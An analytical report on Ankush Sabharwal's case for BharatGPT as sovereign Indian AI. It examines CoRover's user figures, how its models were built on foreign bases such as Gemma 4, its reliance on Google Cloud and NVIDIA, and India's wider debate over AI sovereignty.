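# Ankush Sabharwal's case for BharatGPT as sovereign Indian generative AI

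## Sabharwal, CoRover and the launch of BharatGPT

Ankush Sabharwal is an Indian software engineer and the founder and chief executive of CoRover.ai, a Bengaluru company that builds chatbots, voice assistants and video assistants for businesses and government bodies. Since 2023 CoRover has marketed BharatGPT, a family of language models and the assistant platform that uses them. ("Bharat" is the Hindi name for India.) Sabharwal presents BharatGPT as sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run and control without a foreign party's permission. He also claims that CoRover's assistants have more than a billion users.

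### From bank software to a railway chatbot

Sabharwal comes from Rajouri, a remote district in the far north of India. In *Bootstrapping an AI Chatbot Startup with a Paycheck*, he told Mitra (2023) that he joined the IT services firm Wipro in 2004 on a scheme that combined a job with a four-year master's-level course in software engineering. He then spent years at companies that supplied banking and mortgage software. He started CoRover part-time in 2016 and put a quarter of his salary into it. Entrepreneur lists Kunal Bhakhri and Manav Gandotra as the other founders.

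The idea came from banking. Banks offered much the same accounts and used technology from the same suppliers, so Sabharwal concluded that customer service set a bank apart. Hiring more call-centre staff for every new channel was not practical. He told Mitra that companies such as IBM sold tools for making chatbots, and that services firms such as Wipro and Infosys used those tools to build them. CoRover offered both its own software and the work of setting it up in one contract, under the label "Chatbot-as-a-Service".

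CoRover's first large customer was the Indian Railway Catering and Tourism Corporation (IRCTC), the state-run company that sells rail tickets online. Its chatbot for IRCTC, AskDisha, went live in October 2018, according to Travel Heights. Instead of charging IRCTC, CoRover sold advertising inside the chatbot and gave IRCTC most of the proceeds. Explaining this arrangement to Mitra, Sabharwal said that good algorithms were often free to download but data from real users was scarce, and that he would consider the product ready once it had a hundred million users.

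AskDisha did not write its own answers then. A passenger who asked about taking a pet on a train got a list of related questions, clicked on one and read a prepared reply. In *AI is Here to Cut Costs, Not to Replace Manpower* (Gupta, 2024), Sabharwal recalled that he used to assure clients that "we don't manufacture answers", and added that CoRover now does generate them. This matters for the user figures because CoRover had gathered most of its claimed audience before it had a generative product.

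Covid emptied the trains, and the advertising income fell to zero. Around the same time, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which created the country's instant-payment system UPI, approached CoRover for its own assistant, and banks followed. In September 2023 Sabharwal told Mitra that CoRover had about 70 banks as clients and a staff of 40 to 45. Revenue in the previous year had been $1.4 million. The company then seems to have grown quickly. In 2024 he claimed more than 60 client organisations, and Inc42's *How BharatGPT’s Indic-First LLM Is Bridging Language Barriers, Empowering Enterprises* reported projects worth over one billion rupees (100 crore, or roughly $12 million) for the following twelve months. The clients included the Life Insurance Corporation of India (LIC), the large state-owned insurer. Meanwhile, CoRover was closing its companies in the United States and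 Britain to concentrate on Indian demand.

BharatGPT has followed the same route to market. CoRover runs no public chat page for it like ChatGPT's, so passengers use it on the railway's site and policyholders on the insurer's. Part of the reason is technical. Sabharwal told Mitra that general chatbots do well on general questions, but an institution needs answers from its own documents. His example was a large Indian bank whose procedures changed daily as regulators sent amendments. Staff added each amendment to the system, and the assistant answered from that material. The reason is probably also commercial. An institution brings an audience, documents and a budget, and a firm of 45 people could hardly have paid for a free service to the whole country. On its *BharatGPT* product page, CoRover does promise consumer chatbots "eventually", with names such as BankGPT and KisanGPT.

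### How a model is made, and which parts can be sovereign

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, a developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions of the next word. This stage takes the most data and computing power, and it produces a foundation model, which others can adapt to particular tasks. The second stage, fine-tuning, continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as customer-service conversations in Tamil. Many developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone can download such an open-weight model and fine-tune it without paying for the pretraining.

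Someone must then host the model, which means running it on computers that receive questions and send back replies. Once hosted, an assistant can also use documents that were never in its training data. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first searches a client's files for relevant passages, and the model writes its answer from them. The bank needs something like this to keep up with its daily amendments, since models aren't retrained every day.

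In September 2023 Sabharwal described CoRover's method to Mitra: "we have taken the open source, finetuned it, and added our own parameters". He said the result was "hosted in India". NVIDIA's *CoRover.ai Delivers Scalable and Cost-Efficient AI for Indian Markets* likewise describes BharatGPT as a model fine-tuned for 22 Indic languages. By contrast, Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the developer of Chariot-1, a pair of models for text and speech, pretrained them from scratch in India. The government launched Chariot-1 in November 2026 under its IndiaAI Mission, the public programme that funds Indian AI.

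Whether a fine-tuned model counts as sovereign depends on which layer of the technology one has in mind.

Data is the easiest layer to secure. Data residency means keeping data on computers inside the country, whoever owns them. A foreign cloud company with an Indian data centre can provide this, but it still answers to its home government and can end the service.

A firm that has downloaded an open-weight model can inspect, alter and move its copy, and the original developer cannot switch it off. To get a next-generation model, the firm must wait for the same developer to release one, unless someone in India pays to pretrain one. A firm that only sends questions to a model on a foreign provider's servers has much less control, since it can lose access overnight.

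Who owns and operates the computers is a separate question from where they are located. The chips are a harder issue. India imports the graphics processors (GPUs) that run its most demanding AI systems, as i24NEWS's *India has a different ambition in the global AI race* (2026) noted, and Sabharwal conceded there that Indian production at that level is still a work in progress. A foreign government could stop new shipments, though processors already in India would keep working.

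Speakers don't always say when they move from one of these layers to another. i24NEWS described sovereign AI as control over everything from chips to applications. On its product page, CoRover gives "data sovereignty" as a reason for hosting BharatGPT on Google's cloud, which concerns only the data layer. The strictest standard would exclude every Indian model that runs on imported GPUs, including Chariot-1 if it uses them, while the loosest would include any foreign model hosted in a Mumbai data centre.

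### The launch and later releases

BharatGPT has no single launch date. CoRover applied for the trademark in February 2023, according to Inc42. In the interview of early September that year, Sabharwal still said that CoRover would launch a generative product "soon". Analytics India Magazine's *Introducing BharatGPT, an Indic ChatGPT* reported the announcement of a model for "more than 12" Indian languages. The exact date of that report is uncertain, but the count suggests that it came before December, when CoRover was advertising more than 14. The name was in use by 29 November, when *India's BharatGPT Attracts Google's Attention* (Tiwari, 2023) reported that Google was considering a $4 million investment in BharatGPT's maker.

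The formal launch came on 12 December 2023, in a joint announcement with Google Cloud, which hosts the platform. Lokmat Times' *CoRover and Google Cloud Partner to Bring BharatGPT* (2023) carried the press release that afternoon. "2023" is therefore safe for the announcement and "December 2023" for the launch. Several products have since appeared under the name:

- **December 2023:** the BharatGPT platform, for text, voice and video in more than 14 Indian languages.
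- **December 2024:** BharatGPT-3B-Indic, which CoRover's *BharatGPT-3B-Indic* (2024) introduced as a "sovereign" model fine-tuned for Indic languages. "3B" stands for three billion parameters.
- **June 2025:** BharatGPT Mini, a model of about 534 million parameters that works offline in 14 languages. CoRover unveiled it at the VivaTech fair in Paris, as Analytics India Magazine's *CoRover Launches BharatGPT Mini, 534 Mn Parameter Model in 14 Indic Languages* reported.
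- **February 2026:** a desktop appliance.
- **2026:** BharatGPT-Instruct.

The 3B and Mini releases are small language models that can run on a laptop or a single server. They are distinct from the hosted platform of 2023, so a claim about one of the three, such as that it works without the internet, may not apply to the others.

### More than a billion users

CoRover's user figure predates BharatGPT. When NPCI launched its assistant, PAi, CoRover said its chatbot technology reached over 20 crore (200 million) consumers, as Electronics For You's *NPCI Launches AI Virtual Assistant PAi* reported. By the launch of BharatGPT, the figure had grown sixfold. The press release, which also ran as ThePrint's *CoRover and Google Cloud Partner to Bring BharatGPT*, said CoRover had "already served more than 1.25 Billion users", and then introduced BharatGPT as new. The figure therefore refers to people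 who had used, or could have used, the earlier chatbots.

The user count was soon attributed to BharatGPT. A comparison table on CoRover's product page gives BharatGPT more than a billion users and ChatGPT more than 100 million, although the text above it says that most of the existing assistants "would be using BharatGPT" in the future. In April 2024 Gupta repeated the comparison, attributing it to the startup. Inc42 went further and credited the platform with more than a billion users "in less than six months".

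Sabharwal himself was more careful in the same article, referring to "more than 130 Cr users who have access to our virtual assistants". That is 1.3 billion people in a country of around 1.4 billion. Everyone who opens the railway's booking site has access to AskDisha, including those who close the chat window at once. The total has also stayed flat. Gupta (2025), in *Conversational AI Architect*, again gave 1.3 billion, and in November 2026 Sabharwal told i24NEWS that the company's platforms were seeing more than a billion. A count of active users would hardly stay flat for three years while new clients and products arrived, so the figure more likely covers everyone with access, which would stop growing as it neared the whole population.

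IRCTC has published figures that allow a partial check. Passengers booked about 8.12 lakh (812,000) tickets through AskDisha in the financial year 2025–26, according to IRCTC data in a news-agency report carried by Asianet Newsable. IRCTC sold an average of 14.53 lakh (1.453 million) tickets a day through all its online channels that year, so the chatbot accounted for about one online ticket in 650.

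AskDisha handles refunds, cancellations and questions about ticket status as well as bookings, so 812,000 is a minimum for its use. A testimonial from IRCTC on CoRover's website mentions more than 100,000 queries a day, or some 36 million a year. At that rate, AskDisha would need about 36 years to reach 1.3 billion people, even if each query came from a different person. The other clients would have to supply nearly all of the rest, and neither LIC nor NPCI appears to have published a count for its assistant.

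Still, an honest tally could pass a billion if it added up the audiences of several large websites without removing duplicates. IRCTC's *Internet Ticketing*, for example, records 8,911 lakh (891 million) passengers on e-tickets in 2024–25, counting a frequent traveller again on every trip. CoRover does not seem to have explained its method, so this is a guess at the arithmetic.

None of these figures is for BharatGPT alone. Sabharwal told Inc42 that PAi, on NPCI's site, answers familiar questions from a prepared list and uses BharatGPT only when the list fails. CoRover says this design saves computing power because simpler layers handle frequent questions and the generative model is used last. A person can therefore use a CoRover assistant without reading any text generated by BharatGPT. IRCTC says it added generative answers to AskDisha on 31 December 2024, more than a year after CoRover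 announced its figure of 1.25 billion.

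## His arguments for AI that India builds and controls

Sabharwal has made his case for sovereign AI across interviews and conference appearances, mostly through four arguments. He argues that Indian data should stay in India and belong to the people who create it, that the armed forces and the government need systems no outsider can read or switch off, that India shouldn't depend on foreign suppliers, and that most Indians need AI in a language other than English. Some of these aims require only a data centre in India, some require a copy of the model's parameters (its "weights") on Indian machines, and a few require a model that Indians trained from scratch.

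### Data that stays in India and belongs to its creators

When CoRover partnered with the cloud and telecoms company Tata Communications, Sabharwal promised that Indian businesses and government bodies could use AI "while retaining control over data and operations within the country". In TechGraph's *India's BharatGPT Moment*, he said that clients could also run BharatGPT on their own premises to comply with regulations. Local hosting is enough to provide this control and compliance.

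In September 2026 he extended his argument to data ownership, asking in exchange4media's *BharatGPT Founder's Warning* (2026), "Why LLM [large language model] becomes the owner of the data?" He wants AI companies to act as custodians, much as database software stores records without owning them. Creators could refuse to let AI companies use their work, give it away, or charge a share of the value it generates, and he thinks they should at least get attribution. Indian law may not guarantee them even that. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court held provisionally that OpenAI's training on articles from the news agency ANI could count as fair dealing.

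Ownership in this sense depends on consent and payment, not on where the servers are. An Indian company can use people's words without asking as easily as an American one can. The same concern applies to CoRover's own data. At the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, Sabharwal said that BharatGPT drew on text, voice and video that the company had collected over the years, and that its billion users had left it "rightly placed with the right ingredients" (Republic World, *India Needs Purpose-Driven AI, Not One-Size-Fits-All*). In another summit session, he said BharatGPT belonged to the whole of India because everyone had contributed their language and voice (transcribed in Digital Watch, *Need and Impact of Full Stack Sovereign AI by CoRover BharatGPT*, 2026). A passenger who asked AskDisha about a refund probably didn't see the question as a contribution. By his September standard,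 CoRover owes such users a choice and perhaps a share of the proceeds, but he does not seem to have explained how it asked for their consent.

Sabharwal also told Republic World that a sovereign model must start in India and that "all the ingredients should be from India", by which he meant the data. Taken literally, this standard would allow only models pretrained from scratch on Indian data. It would rule out the method he described to Mitra in 2023, fine-tuning open-source models, because a foreign open-weight model has already learned from an enormous amount of mostly non-Indian text.

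### Systems that no outsider can read or switch off

Comparing BharatGPT with ChatGPT and Gemini, Sabharwal told Republic World that his model "works on edge, on device, on your desk" and is therefore more secure. Running a model locally supports this claim to a point, because questions need not leave the building and no foreign provider can end the service.

His most prominent defence customer came the same month. On 26 February 2026, Aviation & Defence Universe (2026) reported that the "Indian Army's Department of Military Affairs" had selected CoRover to set up a "Sovereign AI-ML Lab" (ML stands for machine learning) running on BharatGPT. Army personnel would learn there to design and launch AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The agents would automate routine work, support decisions, and help with communication and knowledge management. The lab is therefore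 mainly for training. The announcement mentions tools for "operational" and "strategic" needs but describes no system in military use.

Everything public about the lab seems to come from CoRover. The article reads like a company press release and quotes only Sabharwal, who called the lab "a pivotal step toward strengthening India's self-reliance in AI". It quotes no Army officer and doesn't give the contract value, location, opening date or number of trainees. It describes the platform's security as "military-grade", which isn't a particular standard. The customer is also unclear, because the Department of Military Affairs belongs to the Ministry of Defence and serves all three armed services.

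A military user needs the model's weights and an "air-gapped" computer, one cut off from outside networks, to get privacy and continuity. The origin of the weights hardly matters for this purpose, because an American or Chinese open-weight model on such a computer in Delhi can't send data to its developer, and the developer can't disable it. Training a model from scratch addresses a further worry, that the original developer planted hidden behaviour that testers would miss.

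Indian officials may be moving towards the stricter standard. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported on 9 November that they could ask critical departments to avoid foreign companies' most capable ("frontier") models altogether. Some defence bodies were already developing air-gapped systems, and officials had asked them to look at models built under the IndiaAI Mission. One official said some domestic models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of frontier models, but did not say how this was measured.

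### Independence from foreign suppliers

If India has sovereign AI, "we'll have the control", Sabharwal said in the session that Digital Watch transcribed. He thought India was well placed to develop it because the raw material of AI is data, and India's 1.4 or 1.5 billion people produce data simply by living. He also saw an export business in providing sovereign AI to other countries, which CoRover had started to do. This offer is odd because a country that buys its AI from CoRover replaces an American supplier with an Indian one, and becomes independent only if CoRover hands over the model's weights.

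Sabharwal said in the same session that India needs energy and infrastructure besides data, because a GPU runs on about 1,000 watts while a brain runs on 20. India also needs the GPUs themselves, and NVIDIA describes an Indian public computing programme that includes tens of thousands of NVIDIA GPUs.

Sabharwal thinks AI can be sovereign and still involve foreign partners. His Financial Express interview with Chowdhary (2026) was headlined *AI sovereignty can coexist with global collaboration*. It appeared during the summit, where CoRover announced products that use Nvidia's speech models and processors. In November he told i24NEWS that Israel would be a natural partner, and that its research and technology firms would complement India's huge market.

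A partnership leaves India in control, in a limited sense, if India can still run the models after the partner leaves. That requires keeping the model weights and the computers in India. To keep improving the models without foreign help, India would also have to pretrain them itself and eventually make the chips.

### Access in Indian languages

Sabharwal estimated at the summit that only about 10 per cent of Indians know English, and 40 to 45 per cent know Hindi. By those figures, even a good Hindi assistant would exclude more than half the country. In Analytics Insight's *From Mahakumbh to Metaverse, Taking AI beyond Internet Connectivity*, he also discussed people without smartphones. CoRover ran a campaign that let people with basic phones and no data connection talk to BharatGPT in regional languages and dialects. He wants BharatGPT to become digital public infrastructure, the Indian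 term for shared systems such as UPI and the national identity scheme Aadhaar.

Language may be the best reason to build Indian AI products, but it is the weakest reason to insist on controlling the model, because a foreign model that works well in Tamil serves a Tamil speaker equally well. Foreign models have also improved. Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian model developer Sarvam AI, acknowledged this in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), but maintained that AI for India has to be native to its languages.

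Control matters for smaller languages because a foreign developer has little commercial reason to collect speech in a dialect with few paying users, while an Indian firm that holds a model's weights can fine-tune it on such speech. There is also a technical argument for training a model from scratch. Developers fix a model's vocabulary of word fragments before pretraining, and a vocabulary designed mainly for English splits text in Indian scripts into many more pieces, which makes answers slower and more expensive. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change that vocabulary.

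### The American restriction of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order showed India that a supplier's home country can cut off access to AI models. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic restored customer access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

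Within hours, people in India were citing the cut-off on social media and television as the reason the country needed sovereign AI, according to an opinion article in ThePrint. In Business Today's *Don't confuse access with ownership* (2026), Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, gave Indians the warning in the title. Sabharwal does not appear to have commented. He said nothing about the cut-off in his long interviews of September and November 2026, which is surprising, since no other event that year supported his case so well.

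The event directly supports his argument about foreign suppliers. It also supports half of his security argument, the fear that an outsider can switch a system off, but it is not evidence that an outsider was reading anything. It has no bearing on who owns data or which languages a model supports. Local hosting would not have helped, because the order applied according to users' nationality, not server location. An Indian firm running an open-weight model on its own computers would not have been affected.

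An insurer that used BharatGPT to answer policyholders was unaffected by the order, but a software company that had lost Fable 5 could not have switched to BharatGPT. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were Anthropic's most advanced systems, and a BharatGPT model with half a billion or three billion parameters cannot replace them in demanding work such as programming.

### From an "Indic ChatGPT" to "not in the race"

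In 2023 Analytics India Magazine introduced BharatGPT as "an Indic ChatGPT", and CoRover invited the same comparison on its product page. Even then, Sabharwal described a narrower aim in his interview with Mitra, saying that he was building for institutions. CoRover seems to have welcomed the comparison as publicity while selling a different product.

By the February 2026 summit, he was rejecting the comparison with foreign models. He told Republic World that they were "very big, no purpose", whereas CoRover wanted its corporate clients to succeed. In March, The Mainstream's *India AI year 2 puts sovereign models to the enterprise test* paraphrased him as saying that companies buy AI out of necessity, not patriotism, and that no mandate forces them to adopt sovereign models. Asked in September whether BharatGPT could become India's first indigenous large language model, he told exchange4media,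 "I'm not in race anyways". In November he said the same of India as a whole, telling i24NEWS, "I think we are not in the race," and arguing that the country should concentrate on practical tools for citizens and businesses.

This is a sensible retreat for a company of CoRover's size, which could never have matched the spending of OpenAI or Google. Sabharwal gave a similar reason in September for not offering a consumer chatbot, saying it would take heavy spending on marketing and on changing people's habits. He still expects India to win on a leaderboard whose terms it sets, but anyone can win a contest that way. In the same interview, he predicted that Indians would be the fastest and largest adopters of AI in the world. Adoption is a better measure because it can be counted, but use of ChatGPT would count towards it as much as use of BharatGPT.

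His remark about necessity implies that the market for sovereign AI is limited. If companies buy on business value alone, they will pay for Indian control only where law, secrecy or the risk of losing access requires it, as in defence or banking. Elsewhere, BharatGPT has to compete on price, languages and service. The business writer Jaspreet Bindra made a related point, telling The Mainstream that sovereignty should never become an excuse for weaker performance.

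### Many small models, and one for each person

Staying out of the race fits Sabharwal's preference for specialised small language models, perhaps "millions of models" in the long run. He told exchange4media that he knows of no single brain that holds all the world's knowledge, and that he doesn't expect one giant model to do so either. At the summit he said that no single model could handle health, finance, travel and law, so CoRover works with a leading insurer on insurance and with financial institutions on banking.

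General-purpose models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already handle all four subjects, so this claim is out of date as a statement about what is possible. It is stronger as advice to an insurer, because small models cost less, respond faster, use less energy and fit on hardware that a client can own, which Sabharwal's security argument depends on. He also told Republic World that small models are less prone to hallucination, or inventing false answers, because they process only relevant data. This is doubtful, since a small model contains less knowledge and can produce false answers when a question strays from its material. Much of the protection more likely comes from the surrounding software. He told TechGraph that CoRover combines its models with document retrieval, checks on prompts and answers, and older language-processing techniques.

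The most ambitious version of his idea is a personal language model for every individual, which would keep that person's data and knowledge under their own control. It would also draw on things people never write down, such as instincts, lived experience and unfiltered reactions, and might come to reflect someone better than a general model trained on published text. To have the control he describes, each person would have to hold the model's weights and run it on a device they control. If CoRover or anyone else hosted the model, the host would be the kind of intermediary he objects to, with access to far more intimate data. He presented the idea as a future possibility and did not explain how a model would learn things nobody has recorded.

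### AGI and jobs

How much India gives up by staying out of the AI race depends on how far the leading models advance. Sabharwal said in September 2026, "We are very very far away from the AGI," meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. He argued that today's systems depend on written data and miss much of human experience.

A system could outperform experts without any lived experience, though, and performance matters more for a national strategy. If such systems arrive sooner than he expects, a country with only small customer-service models will depend on others for most advanced work, and another order like the one in June 2026 would do much more damage.

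Sabharwal's argument about employment began with how Indian IT firms charge. At the summit he described work that once took 100 people and now takes ten, or even two. A firm that bills by the hour loses 98 per cent of its income from a job when two people can do it instead of 100. He wants such firms to charge for the value of the result, as CoRover says it does, and expects cheaper solutions to create demand for more of them. Clients would have to agree to this, however, and a client who knows that two people did the work will ask rivals for a lower price. In September he accepted that AI would displace jobs, and suggested that if it ever did every task, people would have to ask why they needed jobs and money at all, though he considers AI of that kind very far away.

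### Nilekani and Raghavan

Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys and architect of Aadhaar, has championed India as the world's AI "use-case capital", a country that should lead in applying AI regardless of who builds the models. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) contrasts his position with Raghavan's warning of "technological colonisation", which the June restriction seemed to support.

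Money is a large part of the argument for concentrating on uses. The Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026) compared the IndiaAI Mission's budget, around $1.2 billion over five years, with the $91 billion that Google's parent company Alphabet spent on capital projects in 2025. The think tank recommended open-source models, practical uses and wide adoption over trying to build everything in India. Nilekani's side can also point to open-weight models as a partial answer to the June restriction.

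Raghavan thinks this leaves India in a colonial position. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026, comparing this to when India exported cotton and imported cloth. He argues that the questions Indians put to foreign systems leave the country and help train better foreign models, which then attract more Indian users. This applies best to consumer services, since many business contracts forbid such training. Sarvam has trained a model with 105 billion parameters, and Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* credits its models to a team of fifteen young engineers. The company plans a trillion-parameter model for coding, cybersecurity and work on biomolecules. Business Standard reported that small models cannot do this work, which directly challenges Sabharwal's preference for them.

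Even Sarvam does not apply Raghavan's standard to everything it offers. On the day of his speech, it opened Token Factory, a service that runs its own and other developers' models on GPUs in India. Some of the open-weight models it planned to support are Chinese. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan described the resulting dispute over whether a company with government-supported computing should build a business on foreign models.

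Sabharwal talks about control much as Raghavan does, but his business is closer to Nilekani's programme. Nilekani's view supports CoRover's business but gives it little reason to call its product sovereign, since a railway chatbot is equally useful whoever trained the model behind it. A foreign open-weight model that CoRover fine-tunes and runs in India solves half the problem by Raghavan's test, because the data stays in India but much of the intelligence is still imported.

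Palit and Kaur (2026), in *India's Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions*, proposed combining public-private partnerships and open-source collaboration now with a gradual build-up of domestic capability. CoRover could fit into such a plan as a company that deploys models, but someone else would still need to pretrain them.

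## What BharatGPT is built from and whom it depends on

CoRover relies on other organisations at almost every step of answering a question. PAi, the assistant on NPCI's website, is a good example because Sabharwal has described how it works.

### One question to PAi

Suppose someone asks PAi in Tamil why a UPI payment is still pending. If NPCI's prepared list has no answer, BharatGPT writes one from the client's documents and adds references, as Sabharwal told Inc42. CoRover's product page lists three steps before generation. The software first suggests related questions, then tries fixed rules that match patterns to replies, then uses a model trained on labelled examples.

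The Tamil may pass through Bhashini, the Indian government's language translation programme. In a testimonial on the same page, Bhashini's Amitabh Nag says the programme provides multilingual and voice support for NPCI and IRCTC.

If NPCI's documents don't contain the answer to a question, PAi may then send it to another company's model. In a recent description of its platform, CoRover lists four layers: classic language processing, document retrieval, "General LLMs" and the internet. It describes the whole platform as "Powered by BharatGPT + 3rd party LLMs". On the card (the public description) of its 3B model, CoRover also says that the platform uses "Generally Available LLMs". NPCI does not seem to have said whether PAi uses the general LLM layer. Whether it does may matter more to a payments body than where BharatGPT came from, because a question sent to a foreign provider's model leaves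 the client's control.

### Google's cloud and American law

Google Cloud supplied generative AI technology as well as computing when BharatGPT launched in December 2023. The press release carried by Lokmat Times said that BharatGPT would support 14 languages "With Google Cloud generative AI technology". According to Zee News' *CoRover And Google Cloud Partner To Bring BharatGPT, India's ChatGPT Rival*, Google would also help CoRover "enhance and scale" BharatGPT as its cloud provider.

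The announcement didn't name the generative technology, but Google Cloud's undated customer story about CoRover gives more detail. CoRover rents GPUs, storage and databases from Google, and had no servers on its own premises when the story was written. It also uses Google's services for speech recognition, speech synthesis and translation, and its clients can choose Gemini, Google's proprietary model, to power their assistants. Google's software adds machines automatically when railway tickets go on sale and traffic rises more than tenfold.

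Indian law requires local storage only for some kinds of data. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which the government is phasing in, lets personal data leave the country by default. Section 16 allows the government to restrict transfers to countries it names, and keeps stricter rules for particular industries in force. One such rule is the Reserve Bank of India's April 2018 directive that payment system operators store their payment data only in India. The directive probably doesn't cover a general question about a pending payment, but it might cover transaction details typed into the chat.

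American law can still reach data stored locally. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order, and Google can contest one in court. A client can encrypt its files with keys that Google doesn't hold, but software normally has to decrypt a question before a model can answer it. Sabharwal points out in the customer story that India's IT ministry has approved Google Cloud. That approval is relevant to security standards but does not exempt Google from American orders.

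### The models underneath

CoRover publishes its models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. It describes the 3B model there as "Finetuned", so the model must have been built from another one, which CoRover doesn't name. A model's configuration file normally identifies its architecture, but a user named abhiyanta reported in *Not getting response from model* that the software found no recognised model type in that file when loading the 3B model. Another user did get the model to run, so CoRover may have corrected the file.

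The evidence is much better for the newest release. The Hugging Face page for CoRover's *BharatGPT-Instruct* has the tags "gemma4" and "gemma". Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models, and Gemma 4 is its 2026 generation. AIKosh, the government's model repository, lists the same release as "BharatGPT-Instruct E2B", with a size of 9.57 gigabytes. The list also includes *Param-1-Instruct* (2026) from BharatGen, an unrelated public consortium.

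"E2B" is Google's label for a small version of Gemma 4. Featherless AI's listing for another developer's fine-tuned version, *gemma-4-E2B-it-carexai-sft* (2026), gives its size as 5.1 billion parameters. At two bytes each, that is about 9.5 gigabytes in binary units. The tags, name and file size all point to Gemma 4 as the starting model.

It is harder to tell what BharatGPT Mini was built from. CoRover describes it on AIKosh as "pretrained on large-scale text data". According to the card for *BharatGPT-mini-Indic*, CoRover's later fine-tuned version of Mini, the original pretraining used public text. CoRover does not appear to have published how much text it used, on which computers, or whether its own staff did the pretraining. By contrast, BharatGen reports that it pretrained the 2.9-billion-parameter Param-1 on 7.5 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), using 512 NVIDIA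 H100 processors.

The one large training figure for BharatGPT comes from Google Cloud's customer story, which mentions a dataset of more than two trillion tokens. Sabharwal told Mitra in 2023 that CoRover had fine-tuned an open-source model, so much of that total may come from the original developer's pretraining.

### Google's $50,000

CoRover's work with Gemma also brought it money from Google. On 16 December 2025, Google announced "funding of $50,000 each" for CoRover and the voice AI firm Gnani, both of which were already using Gemma (*Powering India's AI Progress*, 2025).

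Several accounts made this sound like a share purchase, as in Republic World's headline *Google DeepMind invests in CoRover.ai, creator of India’s first large language model*. But Google did not mention shares, and Outlook Business' *Google Steps up India Commitment With $13 Mn for AI Innovation* called the payments grants. The public evidence therefore suggests this was a grant. The amount was one-eightieth of the $4 million investment that Google was reportedly considering in November 2023, and it is too small to give Google much financial influence over CoRover.

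The technical dependence is more important. Google DeepMind said in an announcement, which CoRover quoted on its website, that CoRover was using "Gemma's foundational architecture" to develop a language model for government services. That model may be BharatGPT-Instruct, though CoRover doesn't seem to have confirmed this. Google's *Gemma-fied!* named Sarvam, Soket AI and Gnani as other Indian companies building on Gemma, so using Gemma for one product doesn't prevent a company from pretraining another.

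### American chips and a desktop appliance

CoRover trains and runs its models on NVIDIA A100 and H100 processors, according to the chipmaker, and uses NVIDIA's software for language and speech. NVIDIA says its technology cut the wait for the first piece of an answer by 70 per cent and increased output speed by 20 to 25 per cent, but it gives no absolute times.

CoRover launched the BharatGPT Desk AI Appliance, built on NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips, at the February 2026 summit, as Chowdhary reported. A client that runs its models entirely on such a machine no longer needs Google Cloud to answer questions. BharatGPT Mini needs less hardware. Its offline version runs on Intel's Core Ultra processors and uses Intel's OpenVINO software, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *CoRover, Intel Roll Out BharatGPT Mini for Fully Offline AI*. Intel, an American chipmaker, markets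 Mini as a "Sovereign AI LLM" in its *corover bharatgpt mini partner brief*.

CoRover could hardly have avoided American processors. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that American firms had supplied all 38,000 GPUs in the IndiaAI Mission's computing facility as of early 2026.

### Three tiers of Indian model

Because nearly every developer uses imported chips, a useful test has to look at how the model was made. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, proposed one in August. Agarwal is a senior official at the authority that runs Aadhaar. Their definition has three tiers:

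- **Tier 1, fully indigenous:** an Indian organisation trains the model from scratch on computers in India or under Indian control, with a significant share of Indian data.
- **Tier 2, India-led with global components:** an Indian organisation develops the model but may use foreign cloud computers, foreign training software or a mixture of Indian and global data.
- **Tier 3, India-adapted:** an Indian organisation fine-tunes or otherwise adapts a foreign model.

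Agarwal and Jain put Sarvam's 30B and 105B models in Tier 1, although Sarvam trained them on NVIDIA chips. They put Varya, a video model from Avataar AI, in Tier 3 because Avataar derived it from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. They did not classify BharatGPT, but CoRover's own descriptions are enough to place it roughly in a tier.

| Model | Public evidence | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|
| BharatGPT platform (2023) | Sabharwal said CoRover fine-tuned open-source software | Probably 3, but the original model is unknown |
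| BharatGPT-3B-Indic | CoRover calls it fine-tuned and names no original model | Probably 3, unconfirmed |
| BharatGPT Mini and mini-Indic | CoRover calls Mini pretrained but gives few details | Too little evidence |
| BharatGPT-Instruct | Gemma 4 tags, name and file size | 3 |

Mini is CoRover's best chance of a higher tier. If the company pretrained it from scratch, Mini would belong in Tier 2, or in Tier 1 if the computers and data also qualified. A training report describing the data, computers and starting parameters would show which tier is right, and CoRover could publish one without releasing any client's conversations.

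### What a downloaded model protects against

In the interview where Sabharwal said sovereignty can coexist with global collaboration, Chowdhary asked him whether BharatGPT was really India's own AI or "just ChatGPT with an Indian wrapper". Nothing in CoRover's published descriptions suggests that BharatGPT is a renamed ChatGPT. But when a client chooses Gemini, "Indian wrapper" fairly describes that assistant.

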